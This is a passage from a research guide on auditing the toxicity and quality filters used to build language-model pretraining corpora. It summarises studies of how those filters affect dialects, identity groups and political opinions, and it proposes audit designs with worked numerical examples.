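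Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. This suits a study of disagreement, but it means that the 500 sentences exaggerate the error rate. Suppose that 80% of all flagged sentences are clear cases, and that people would keep 20% of these. The other 20% are disputed cases, and people would keep 95% of those. People would then keep 35% of all flagged sentences, but 87.5% of a sample in which 90% of the sentences were disputed.

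The students' reasons are more informative than the percentages. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for practical information, including one about examining warts that Dolma's classifier had flagged. They wanted to keep 37 because they represented a group, and 16 because they were first-person testimony. They marked 41 sentences for removal because they treated sex workers as commodities, but 22 for keeping because they made sex workers visible. One of those 22 was an advertisement for "call girls" in Hyderabad. Many developers would remove it, and so would many people who worry about filters erasing minority groups.

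A fairer estimate would use a random sample of flagged sentences for each filter and group, and more annotators, including some from those groups. An auditor who adds extra disputed cases should weight the results so that those cases count in proportion to how common they are.

### Use what authors say about themselves

Some website owners say who they are on an "about" page. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected these pages from 10.3 million websites and paired each with a random page from the same site. They extracted the owner's topic, country and social roles, such as "teacher" or "mother", from the "about" pages. They then ran ten filters on the paired pages, six to judge quality and four to identify English, but none to detect toxicity.

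Lucy and colleagues compared the filters that give scores at two cutoffs. Deleting the lowest-scoring 10% of pages with a copy of GPT-3's quality filter would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages. Keeping only the highest-scoring 10% with a filter trained on pages recommended by Reddit users would keep 43% of game developers' pages. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality filters that give scores.

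Subject matter explained much of this. The filters tended to keep pages on topics that were common in their reference texts, such as news, and to remove pages that sold things. They removed a slightly smaller share of individuals' pages than of organisations', so they didn't simply favour institutions over ordinary people. For example, a set of rules on length, repetition and symbols, first used for a model called Gopher, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'.

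The religious roles are the most relevant to minority views, though a role isn't an opinion on any particular question. The Gopher rules removed only 16% of the pages by self-described atheists, one of the lowest rates for any role. One of the English detectors gave unusually high scores to pages by Christians, Catholics and missionaries. People who hold strong beliefs may write long pages of ordinary prose, which such filters tend to keep.

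The English detectors treated regions less evenly. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Every page in the study had already passed another English detector. Some of the pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that caused detection errors. Asian pages still scored lowest on the English detectors after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and length.

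The study didn't measure race or gender, because few website owners state them and guessing would introduce errors. The owners it studied had also chosen to run a website and describe themselves on it, so they are unlikely to resemble people who write only in forums.

Lucy and colleagues released their data, so an auditor could use it to run the missing test of toxicity filters:

1. Find owners who state the identity of interest, such as "lesbian" or "Muslim", and a comparison group who write about similar topics.
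2. Divide each group's paired pages into those that mention the identity and those that don't.
3. Run the toxicity filter on all four sets and compare the removal rates.

If the filter removes more of the group's pages only when they mention the identity, the identity words are probably triggering it, and it should also remove other people's pages that use those words. If it removes more of the group's pages even without a mention, something else about the writing must be responsible, such as style or dialect.

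### Treat older author studies as history

An earlier study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), compared authors by where they live. The researchers rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers on a scale of 0 to 1. Articles from bigger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

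Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, the average score was one percentage point higher for each doubling of local home values and for each additional 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. Schools in wholly rural counties scored about seven points lower than those in wholly urban ones. Together, the study's estimates imply that a school in a wholly rural county where 10% of adults have degrees and homes cost $100,000 would score about 13 points lower than one in a wholly urban county where 60% have degrees and homes cost $800,000. But all the factors combined explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

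The students' topics affected the scores more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while those using "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower. A filter like this could increase the share of political argument in a corpus and favour an impersonal style. Favouring that style might disadvantage views that people mostly support with personal experience, though the study didn't test this.

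Scores were also lower in counties where more people had voted Republican in 2016 (a correlation of −0.33). This doesn't show that the filter penalised conservative opinions, because Republican counties are often more rural and students may not share the politics of their county. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources got similar scores, so the filter wasn't selecting for accuracy.

Both studies of authors tested filters from GPT-3's era or soon after. Many developers have since switched to classifiers trained on a language model's ratings, often of how educational a page is. Even so, the 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still relies on the school-newspaper study to describe which writers quality filters favour.

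*QuRating* (2024) comes closest to updating the older work. It had a language model compare texts on four qualities, trained a rater on the results, and repeated the test on website owners. It kept 10% of pages overall, so a group that the rater treated neutrally would also keep 10%. Selecting for "required expertise" kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of pages by people who called themselves "mommy". Selecting for "facts and trivia" kept 6% of pages by manicurists.

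These results came from a mild form of selection that favored high-rated pages but kept some low-rated ones. The differences between groups were slightly smaller than with the older filters, but they became much larger when the developers kept only the top-rated pages. The selection method can therefore matter as much as the ratings, so an auditor should test the method the developer used.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three current classifiers by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score rose on all three classifiers, from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on a scale up to 5. At the usual threshold, each classifier would have rejected the original but accepted the rewrite for roughly 5% to 7% of documents.

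The rewriting model may also have improved some of the content. But if style accounts for most of the change, people who write informally about subjects they know well are at a disadvantage. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't know who wrote the texts, so their test can't show which groups are most disadvantaged.

Some newer evidence is more reassuring. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) adapted two English quality classifiers to other languages and trained models on the top-scoring 10% of web text in each language (*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*). The models did no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. However, those tests cover facts, and a model can answer factual questions about a region without having been trained on much text by the people who live there.

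### Compare the size of toxicity and quality filters

Filters for quality and length usually remove far more text than toxicity filters, which have drawn most of the public criticism. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb, a popular English corpus, has 15 trillion tokens and that its educational version keeps 1.3 trillion, or 5.4 trillion with a looser threshold. *mOSCAR* (2024) describes a multilingual corpus whose developers removed 70.6% of documents for being too short. Their lists of toxic words then removed between about 0.5% and 2.1%, depending on how much text the language had.

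| Corpus or test | Removed for toxicity | Removed for quality or length |
|---|---|---|
| Stranisci and Hardmeier, mentions | 0.1–4.2% | 11–45% |
| *Apertus*, languages with both filters | 5% of documents | 67% or 90%, depending on training stage |
| *mOSCAR*, documents | 0.5–2.1% | 70.6% |
| *GneissWeb* on FineWeb, tokens | – | 64% or 91% |
| *Dolma*, content | 5.5–7.3% or 29.1–34.9% | – |

General cleaning can remove just as much. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that individual cleaning filters from one well-known pipeline each left between 28.2% and 50.4% of the data. The whole cleaning stage left 13%, before the quality classifier ran.

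*Dolma* is the main counterexample, showing that a toxicity filter can remove a lot of text. It tested two thresholds for its toxicity classifiers, and the stricter one removed about a third of the content. Models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally performed better, but *Dolma* used the looser threshold to keep the corpus large, with stricter filtering planned for future versions. An auditor therefore needs to know the threshold as well as the name of the classifier.

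The amount a filter removes doesn't by itself show how much it changes the mix of voices, but a filter that keeps little has more room to treat groups unequally. Suppose a toxicity filter deletes 5% of most people's pages and 10% of one group's. The selection ratio would be 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so the group's share of the pages would fall by about 5%. In the *QuRating* test of a quality filter, pages by a "mommy" had a 6% chance of being kept, compared with 10% for all pages. That ratio is 0.6, so the group's share fell by 40%.

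A filter that wasn't designed to remove toxicity may therefore remove more voices than one that was. This isn't always the case, since the ratio for African American English under C4's word list was about 0.62 by Dodge and colleagues' figures and 0.68 by Deas and colleagues'.

A quality filter that removes more text than a toxicity filter is not necessarily a substitute for one. *Apertus* did not apply its toxicity filter to educational web text, on the grounds that this text was already filtered. That may be right for the classifier it relied on, but the older quality filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested kept most of the toxic sentences. A developer could therefore lose many authors through a quality filter and still keep most of the abuse.

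An auditor should therefore calculate a selection ratio for every step, not only for the toxicity filter. If a quality filter runs first and removes most of a group's pages, the toxicity filter will have few left to delete, and testing it alone would miss most of the loss. The auditor should also run each filter on the unfiltered text to see what it would remove if the developer changed the order or dropped the other filter.

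## Test whether a filter removes opinions

A filter can delete much of a group's writing without removing the group's opinions, if other people express them in text that the filter keeps. For example, if most people in a Black neighbourhood oppose a new motorway, a blocklist might remove many of their posts in African American English (AAE), while newspapers and a campaign website make the same case in standard English. A filter might also treat dialects and identity mentions equally, yet delete most pages that argue for legalising sex work because they contain the word "sex". Unequal treatment of dialects or groups is a reason to suspect that a filter removes opinions, but an auditor can only find out by comparing how often it deletes texts that take different positions.

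### How a filter could remove an opinion

A filter can remove an opinion because the people who express it mostly write in a dialect that the filter flags. By Deas and colleagues' counts, C4's blocklist kept documents in African American English (AAE) at 0.68 times the rate of other documents. If half the texts supporting a view were in AAE and the blocklist treated the other half like other documents, the view's texts would survive at 0.84 times the rate of other documents. The loss would be smaller if more of the texts came from people who don't write in AAE.

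Some opinions are hard to express without words that filters flag. People who describe racism often have to quote racist insults, and people who campaign for sexual health or sex workers' rights have to mention sex. The same problem affects advice on harm reduction, which aims to make drug use safer for people who don't stop. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* argues that platforms' broad rules and automated searches for banned words catch such advice, though it is a discussion article and doesn't measure how much is lost. How much this favors one side of a debate depends on the subject. Supporters and opponents of legal prostitution both have to name it, but an opponent of sex education can write about "family values" and avoid every word on C4's list.

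Finally, the opinion may itself be an attack on a group. Developers usually want their filters to remove such text, and Apertus's developers want it removed even when the wording is calm.

### Decide whether removing hateful opinions counts as a loss

One reason not to count the removal of hateful text as a loss of opinions is that developers delete it so that their models won't repeat it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, argue that giving every opinion an equal chance could violate constitutions or human rights, and cite the defence of Nazism as an example. A model can also learn what hateful people believe from historians and journalists who write about them.

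However, Habibi and colleagues warn that broad public agreement has often suppressed minority opinions. Sap and colleagues found that raters disagree about what is hateful, partly because of their own beliefs. Toxicity classifiers also often flag text that quotes hate to oppose it. If the filter removes this text too, a model may not learn about hateful views from their critics.

An auditor doesn't have to settle this argument, but should report the removal of hateful opinions separately. Before running the filter, it's best to list the positions the developer means to remove, because afterwards it is tempting to call any missing view hateful. For immigration, the list might include the claim that immigrants are subhuman but not the claim that the country should admit fewer of them.

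### Compare how much the filter keeps on each side

The direct test has four steps:

1. Choose one disputed question, write down both positions, and use a survey to establish which position fewer people hold.
2. Collect texts about the question from the corpus as it was before the filter ran.
3. Ask people to label the position each text takes and, separately, how abusive its wording is.
4. Run the filter and calculate the share of texts it keeps on each side, both overall and among texts with similar wording.

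C4 would suit this test because versions with and without the blocklist are public, but no published study appears to have run the test on C4 or any other pretraining crawl.

Here is how the results might look, with invented numbers for 10,000 texts about one proposal:

| Wording | Minority texts | Kept | Majority texts | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1,400 | 90% | 7,200 | 97% |
| Heated | 600 | 50% | 800 | 60% |
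| All | 2,000 | 78% | 8,000 | 93.3% |

The selection ratio is 78% divided by 93.3%, or about 0.84, and the minority view's share falls from 20% to 17.3%. Of the minority's texts, 30% are heated, compared with 10% of the majority's. If 30% of the majority's texts had been heated too, the filter would have kept 85.9% of them (0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 60%). Differences in tone therefore explain 7.4 points of the 15.3-point gap between the two sides' retention rates. The other 7.9 points remain when tone is the same, so something besides tone must also affect what the filter removes.

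The overall ratio measures how much the balance of opinion in the corpus changed, whatever the reason. The comparison at equal tone shows whether supporters of the minority view could have avoided the loss by writing more politely.

To find out what causes the remaining gap, the auditor can compare texts that also match in dialect. If the gap disappears, dialect probably explains it. If the filter is a blocklist, the auditor can easily list the words that triggered each removal. If it is a classifier, the auditor can replace suspect words with neutral ones and score the texts again. If a gap remains after both checks, the classifier may have learned to treat the position itself as toxic.

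Toxicity filters often remove so few texts that an auditor would need a large random sample to compare removal rates. If a filter removes 3% of the minority's texts and 2% of the majority's, the auditor would need about 3,800 labelled texts from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sampling removed and kept texts separately requires far fewer. If a fifth of the texts support the minority view, about 500 removed and 500 kept texts would give a similar chance. Many of them may come from the same few websites, in which case the auditor would need more.

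### Label positions without help from the filter

A language model can label far more texts than people can, but its labels may depend partly on who wrote them. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated an experiment first run on human coders, this time using language models to label political statements as positive, negative or neutral. Naming a party changed the models' labels. Human coders had shown this bias only for extreme parties, but the models also showed it for centre-left and centre-right ones. An auditor should therefore remove the names of parties and politicians before a model labels the texts, and have people check a sample from each side.

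The instructions given to a language model also affect what it flags. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), researchers told models to judge hate speech as a person with left- or right-wing views would. The smallest of the three models flagged more hate speech with a left-wing persona, whichever side the speech targeted. The two larger models were more sensitive to attacks on their persona's own side. This problem affects filtering as well as labelling, because a developer who uses a language model as a filter also has to write instructions for it.

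People should judge the tone, because another toxicity classifier could share the filter's mistakes. Ideally, some judges would come from each side of the dispute, since people may find an opponent's wording ruder than an ally's.

Auditors can also write matched statements that differ in position but not in tone. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) used a similar design to test reward models, comparing left- and right-leaning statements on each topic. It also trained a simple model on short word sequences to see whether style alone could produce the same political bias, and style did not seem to explain most of it. The same design would work for a toxicity filter, but the filter might pass every polite statement, so auditors should add the same insult or swear word to both statements in some pairs and see whether the filter removes only one.

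Rewriting real texts in a neutral tone is riskier because it can remove the opinion. When Habibi and colleagues had a language model rewrite toxic tweets, average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and the rewrites scored an average of 0.97 on an automated measure of similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 is identical. But one tweet that accused the prophet Muhammad of serious crimes became a remark that people have described him in various ways. The average similarity score did not reveal that this opinion was lost, so people need to check that each rewritten text still takes the same position.

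### Do toxicity classifiers treat political camps differently?

Left-leaning and right-leaning posts get similar toxicity scores overall, but the scores differ more on particular issues. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) reports that 18.9% of left-leaning, 21.4% of right-leaning and 4.0% of neutral election posts were toxic. Right-leaning posts scored much higher on foreign policy, while left-leaning posts scored higher on the economy, healthcare and welfare, and guns.

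If a developer deleted every post the classifier labelled toxic, 81.1% of left-leaning posts and 78.6% of right-leaning posts would remain, a right-to-left ratio of 0.97, compared with 96% of neutral posts. The filter would barely change the balance between left and right, but it would remove a larger share of partisan posts than of neutral ones. These figures don't show whether the classifier was wrong, because partisan posts may be more abusive.

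Where comments are posted also matters. *Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube* (2021) used Perspective to score comments. Under left-leaning videos, toxicity was almost the same for liberals (15.7%) and conservatives (15.8%), but under right-leaning videos it was 16.3% for liberals and 14.4% for conservatives. A filter could therefore remove more of one side's comments on one channel and treat both sides equally on another. This is another reason to compare positions within the same kind of website.

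The best evidence on how filters treat positions, rather than political camps, comes from Germany. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) used Perspective to score 3,642 Telegram and Twitter posts, about 19% of which concerned antisemitism. Posts that criticised antisemitism scored higher than posts that endorsed it on every measure except threats. In one pair of short texts, the critical one scored above 0.9 for "identity attack", while the antisemitic one scored below 0.2 on every measure. The critical text contained no abuse, so its tone can't explain the score.

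The comparison across all the posts is less convincing. By the study's percentages, over 90% of the critical posts were tweets, while most of the antisemitic ones came from Telegram. The researchers found the tweets by searching for words related to antisemitism, so the tweets may have contained more words that raise Perspective's scores. The scores could therefore reflect how the researchers collected the posts as well as the posts' positions.

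Even so, the German results show that a filter can miss the opinions it was meant to remove. Perspective gave higher scores to explicit antisemitism than to coded versions, and replacing explicit words with common antisemitic codes could lower a post's score substantially. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found a similar weakness in English. Of the comments that Perspective rated toxic but people didn't, 82% contained profanity. Of the comments that people rated toxic but Perspective didn't, 39% were attacks on an identity group and 17% were political attacks. A filter like this would remove many harmless opinions that contain swear words and keep some hateful ones that don't.

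### What disappears when toxic tweets do

Habibi and colleagues came closest to the direct test when they removed toxic political tweets. Insults against politicians were the most affected topic, but tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter also disappeared at high rates. This fits the idea that some subjects are hard to discuss without flagged words, though the filtering may have removed tweets both from people who complain about racism and from people who deny it.

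The experiment also provides some evidence that filtering affects rare opinions most. The remaining tweets were less varied in meaning, which accounted for about 96% of the distortion the researchers measured. They conclude that filtering removes outliers, which they describe as positions people express less often.

That interpretation may be right, but a tweet can also be an outlier because of its wording or subject, and nobody labelled the tweets' positions.

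Counting topics wouldn't show whether a filter removes opinions. If each side wrote half the tweets on every topic, a filter could delete one side completely and leave each topic's share of the tweets unchanged. Habibi and colleagues make this point themselves, and say that removing toxic tweets also shifted the mix of meanings within topics, but they don't report the figures.

### Political sentences that pass the filters

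In the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, annotators wanted to keep 54 sentences because they expressed political viewpoints, and to remove 17 because their political framing was slanted. One of the 54 accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring foreigners into the country as voters. An annotator warned that removing it would mean a "loss of some political points of view".

None of the audit's four pretraining filters flagged that sentence, but all three guardrails did. A model could therefore learn this opinion from its training data, and a guardrail could still block it when someone used the assistant. Another result in the audit also suggests that guardrails flag political content more than filters do. Of the sentences that passed every filter but that the guardrail Qwen3Guard flagged, 22.8% were in its "politically sensitive" category.

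One sentence can't establish how often this happens, and the audit doesn't report how many of the 54 had been flagged by any filter. The annotators' reasons show that these decisions involve political opinions, but they don't show whether filters remove one side's opinions more often than the other's.

### Left and right in the training data

Ceron and colleagues (revised 2026) conducted the most detailed study of political positions in pretraining corpora. They randomly sampled documents from four corpora used to train three models, excluding the code and mathematics sections. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

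The researchers also measured positions on eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then divided by their sum. The score runs from −1 (every document that takes a side opposes the policy) to 1 (every one supports it). To get a similar score for the models, they put each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to a model 2,160 times in varied wording and recorded how often it agreed. The last column of the table shows how closely the two sets of scores matched across the eight issues.

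| Corpus and model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. The imbalance was larger in two datasets used for Olmo 3's post-training, at 6.28 to one and 4.46 to one. Ceron and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.88, which includes post-trained versions of Olmo 3. The average for the four pairs in the table is 0.84.

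The ratios depend on the classifier's accuracy. In a test on news articles, it recognised 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger. It also labelled 14% of neutral articles as political. That rate must be much lower for ordinary web pages, since the classifier labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But even a 1% error rate among neutral pages would account for about a sixth of those labels. Ceron and colleagues also counted pages from left- and right-leaning news outlets and found an imbalance in the same direction. This is weak support, because their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, and they counted only pages the classifier had already labelled political.

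The four corpora contained very similar positions on the eight issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. Ceron and colleagues infer that filtering and other curation has only a limited effect on a corpus's overall political direction. However, the Pile and RefinedWeb, which they describe as the least curated, differed significantly from the other two in the strength of their positions on foreign and economic policy.

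This is somewhat reassuring about curation in general, but it is weak evidence about toxicity filters. The study doesn't compare one crawl before and after a filter, and the corpora also differ in their sources. The published account of Dolma 3 doesn't list a toxicity classifier. The imbalance between left and right could have arisen before any filtering, through who writes online or which sites a crawler can reach.

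An average can also hide the loss of a rare view. If 5 of 100 documents support a policy and 95 oppose it, the average score is −0.90. If a filter removes half of the supporting documents and none of the others, the score falls only to −0.95.

The correlation with the models' answers does not prove cause either, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. It rests on only eight issues, and the researchers' wording makes a high correlation easier to reach. Some issues are policies that the left tends to support, such as more welfare, and others are policies it tends to oppose, such as restricting migration. A corpus and a model that both leaned left would score high on the first kind and low on the second, even if they differed in how strongly they leaned on each issue. Because the four corpora are so similar, a model might also match another model's corpus as closely as its own.

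*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 topics in C4 and found strong left-leaning positions on social issues such as abortion and LGBTQ rights, but more balance on economic ones. Its published summary doesn't mention a comparison of C4 with and without the blocklist. The social topics would be a good place to start that comparison, because they involve more of the identity and sexual words that filters flag.

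### Don't treat left and right as majority and minority

Left and right are also the wrong categories for finding minority views. Few people want to abolish prisons, a left-wing view, while many want longer sentences for violent crime, usually a right-wing one. Counting all left-wing documents together would mix popular opinions with very rare ones.

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) compared parties by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. The study tested ten models on party programmes and parliamentary speeches, grouping texts so that their lengths were similar across parties. It then ranked five party families across ten languages, with higher scores for programmes that the models predicted better. Equal treatment would have given each family a score of 2.0, but social democrats scored between 3.0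 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical-right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. In Portugal, the models needed about a fifth more information to encode sentences from the programme of the far-right party Chega than from that of the Socialist Party.

The left-wing family scored between 1.5 and 2.2, close to equal treatment, although far-left parties do fare worse than social democrats in the rankings, as Lerner and Yvon say. Models therefore don't predict every position outside the mainstream equally badly. Nationalist parties also aren't always small, so even these results don't divide opinions neatly into minority and majority ones.

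The pattern was much the same before and after post-training, which suggests that it begins in pretraining. But a model could predict a party's text badly because the corpus contained little of it, because the party used unusual words, or because a filter had removed similar texts. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in whether their training data went through the filter.

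## Compare models trained with and without the filter

To measure how a filter affects a model, researchers have to train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then compare the two. Counting deleted texts isn't enough, because a model might still learn a dialect well from the texts that remain, or might learn little of it even without the filter because the dialect was already rare. A few researchers have done this, and strict filtering made their models worse at predicting African American English (AAE) and text about minority groups. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a toxicity filter keeps a model from learning an opinion.

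### Keep everything the same except the filter

A good experiment has four steps:

1. Make three versions of one corpus: unfiltered, filtered, and cut at random to the size of the filtered one.
2. Train the same kind of model on each version for the same number of steps, and repeat each run a few times, because two runs on identical text produce slightly different models.
3. Collect harmless texts that none of the models has seen, some by or about members of minority groups and some by or about other people.
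4. Compare how well the models predict each kind of text.

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its *loss*. At each position in the text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is the average of these values. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a rise of 0.1 in loss raises perplexity by about 10%.

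Suppose the model trained on randomly reduced text has a loss of 4.8 on White-aligned tweets and 5.6 on AAE tweets, and the model trained on filtered text has losses of 4.9 and 5.9. The filter raised the loss by 0.1 on White-aligned tweets and 0.3 on AAE tweets. The difference of 0.2 is the extra harm to AAE, or about 22% more perplexity. Comparing 5.9 with 4.9 would exaggerate the harm, because the model trained without the filter was already worse at AAE.

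The randomly reduced version matters because a model may get worse from having less text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) included this control in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, where they trained small models on a corpus of 100 million words in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences made the models slightly worse at language tests and much less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences to their opposites. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered the test scores equally but reduced the preference for stereotypes less. The lower scores were therefore due to the loss of text, but most of the fall in stereotyping was due to the removal of toxicity.

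This result also suggests that not every effect of a toxicity filter harms minority groups. But Trhlik and colleagues measured stereotypes about groups and didn't test dialects or opinions.

### What strict filtering did to a model in 2021

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports the fullest test of a toxicity filter on dialect and identity text. The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on a version of C4 that had already been through the blocklist, so their results show the effect of a further filter. They scored every document with Perspective and trained three more models on the documents left after removing those that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05.

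To measure toxic output, they had each model continue the beginnings of 100,000 web texts, 25 times each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The last two columns show each model's loss on the C4 documents that Perspective rated least toxic (below 0.1) and most toxic (0.5 or above).

| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text |
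|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The filter made the models' output less toxic, as intended, including in the judgment of human raters. Even the mildest filter made the model much worse at predicting toxic text, but barely changed how well it predicted the least toxic text. The strictest filter hurt prediction more generally, and the model trained with it predicted C4 only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

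These thresholds are far lower than those moderators use. Only 0.6% of the documents in this version of C4 had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more, so nearly everything the filters removed was rated more likely harmless than toxic. A developer who removed only documents above 0.8 would probably see much smaller effects, both good and bad.

Welbl and colleagues then tested the models on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. Before filtering, the losses for female and male actors were almost identical, at 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for female actors than for male actors, and more for African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than for European Americans. The Hispanic American sentences had been easier to predict than the European American ones (3.46 against 3.68), yet filtering raised their loss the most, so it created a disadvantage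 that had not existed before. Because the sentences came from Wikipedia, their wording is unlikely to explain the result.

The dialect test used 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in White-aligned English. Filtering widened an existing gap in loss between the two sets. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on the AAE tweets and 4.77 on the others, so its perplexity was more than twice as high on the AAE tweets.

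This finding is less clear than the one about Wikipedia sentences, because the tweets weren't all harmless. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. Filtering made the models worse at any text that Perspective rates as toxic, so some of the extra harm to AAE may come from swearing, which may have been more common in the AAE sample. A new test should use matched pairs of harmless sentences.

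The study also compared the filtered models with a model trained on all of C4, not with one trained on a random 22% of it. Removing text at random would probably make a model worse at every dialect, but it might hurt a rare dialect most, because the model had few examples of it to begin with. Some of the widening gap could come from having less training text.

### A small change in loss can hide a large one in output

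Welbl and colleagues warn that a similar loss for two groups doesn't prove equal treatment, and they give a mathematical reason. Imagine a filter on a model's output that blocks most documents of one kind but lets through a share *ε* of them. For a document of *n* tokens, this can raise the loss per token by at most

−ln(*ε*) / *n*

If the filter lets through one such document in 100, and each has 500 tokens, the loss per token on those documents rises by at most 4.6/500, or about 0.009. Their perplexity rises by less than 1%, although the model now produces them about a hundredth as often. The increase is small because each document's total loss rises by at most 4.6, which is averaged over all its tokens.

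The same can happen when a filter acts on training data. If a corpus lost 99% of the essays for some view, a perfect learner trained on it would rarely write such an essay unprompted. Given the first few lines of one, it could still predict the rest almost as well as before. Real models learn imperfectly, which is why filtering did raise the loss in 2021. A large rise in loss is therefore good evidence of harm, but a small rise doesn't rule harm out. To test whether an opinion is missing, researchers also need to see what the model writes without being given the start of the argument.

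Automatic toxicity scores are another poor guide to what filtered models write. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. One of the researchers read 50 such outputs and judged 34% of them toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear. A developer who kept filtering until the scores reached zero could still be removing mentions of gay people long after most of the abuse had gone.

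### Detoxifying a model that has already been trained

Xu and colleagues reached a similar result in 2021 by trying to make OpenAI's already trained GPT-2 less toxic, rather than by filtering a pretraining corpus. They tested four methods. The first trains the model further on harmless comments. The second, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it generates text. The third, GeDi, combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained to tell toxic from harmless text. The fourth generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

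Detoxification with PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger detoxification widened the gaps. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English (AAE) as on White-aligned English, and GeDi at its strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. Nobody would use a model in that state, but the result shows that detoxification degrades performance on AAE first.

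Xu and colleagues also had people compare the detoxified models' writing with the original's. When the prompt was in AAE, all the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject. This could affect opinions, since the output contains neither side's view when a model changes the subject. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Only the further training on harmless comments resembles filtering, and it took place after GPT-2 had already learned from unfiltered text. A developer therefore can't use these figures to estimate how much harm a pretraining filter would do. The figures do support the explanation that a classifier's mistakes can pass into a model, since all four methods relied on labelled comments of the kind that teach classifiers to associate identity words with abuse.

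### Filtered models recognise toxicity less well

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each and filtered C4 in several ways, starting from the version without the blocklist. They measured the models' toxic output, then trained each model on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text and tested how well it recognised new examples. The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

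| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the *least* toxic text | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Perspective above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model modestly worse at recognising toxicity. Most of the decline was on DynaHate, a set of examples that people wrote to fool hate speech detectors. Scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the two of its four rounds that were used, but by less than two points on two datasets from other sources. Filtering therefore reduced recognition most where identifying hate takes more than spotting familiar words. Using such a model to filter text might repeat some of the mistakes of older classifiers.

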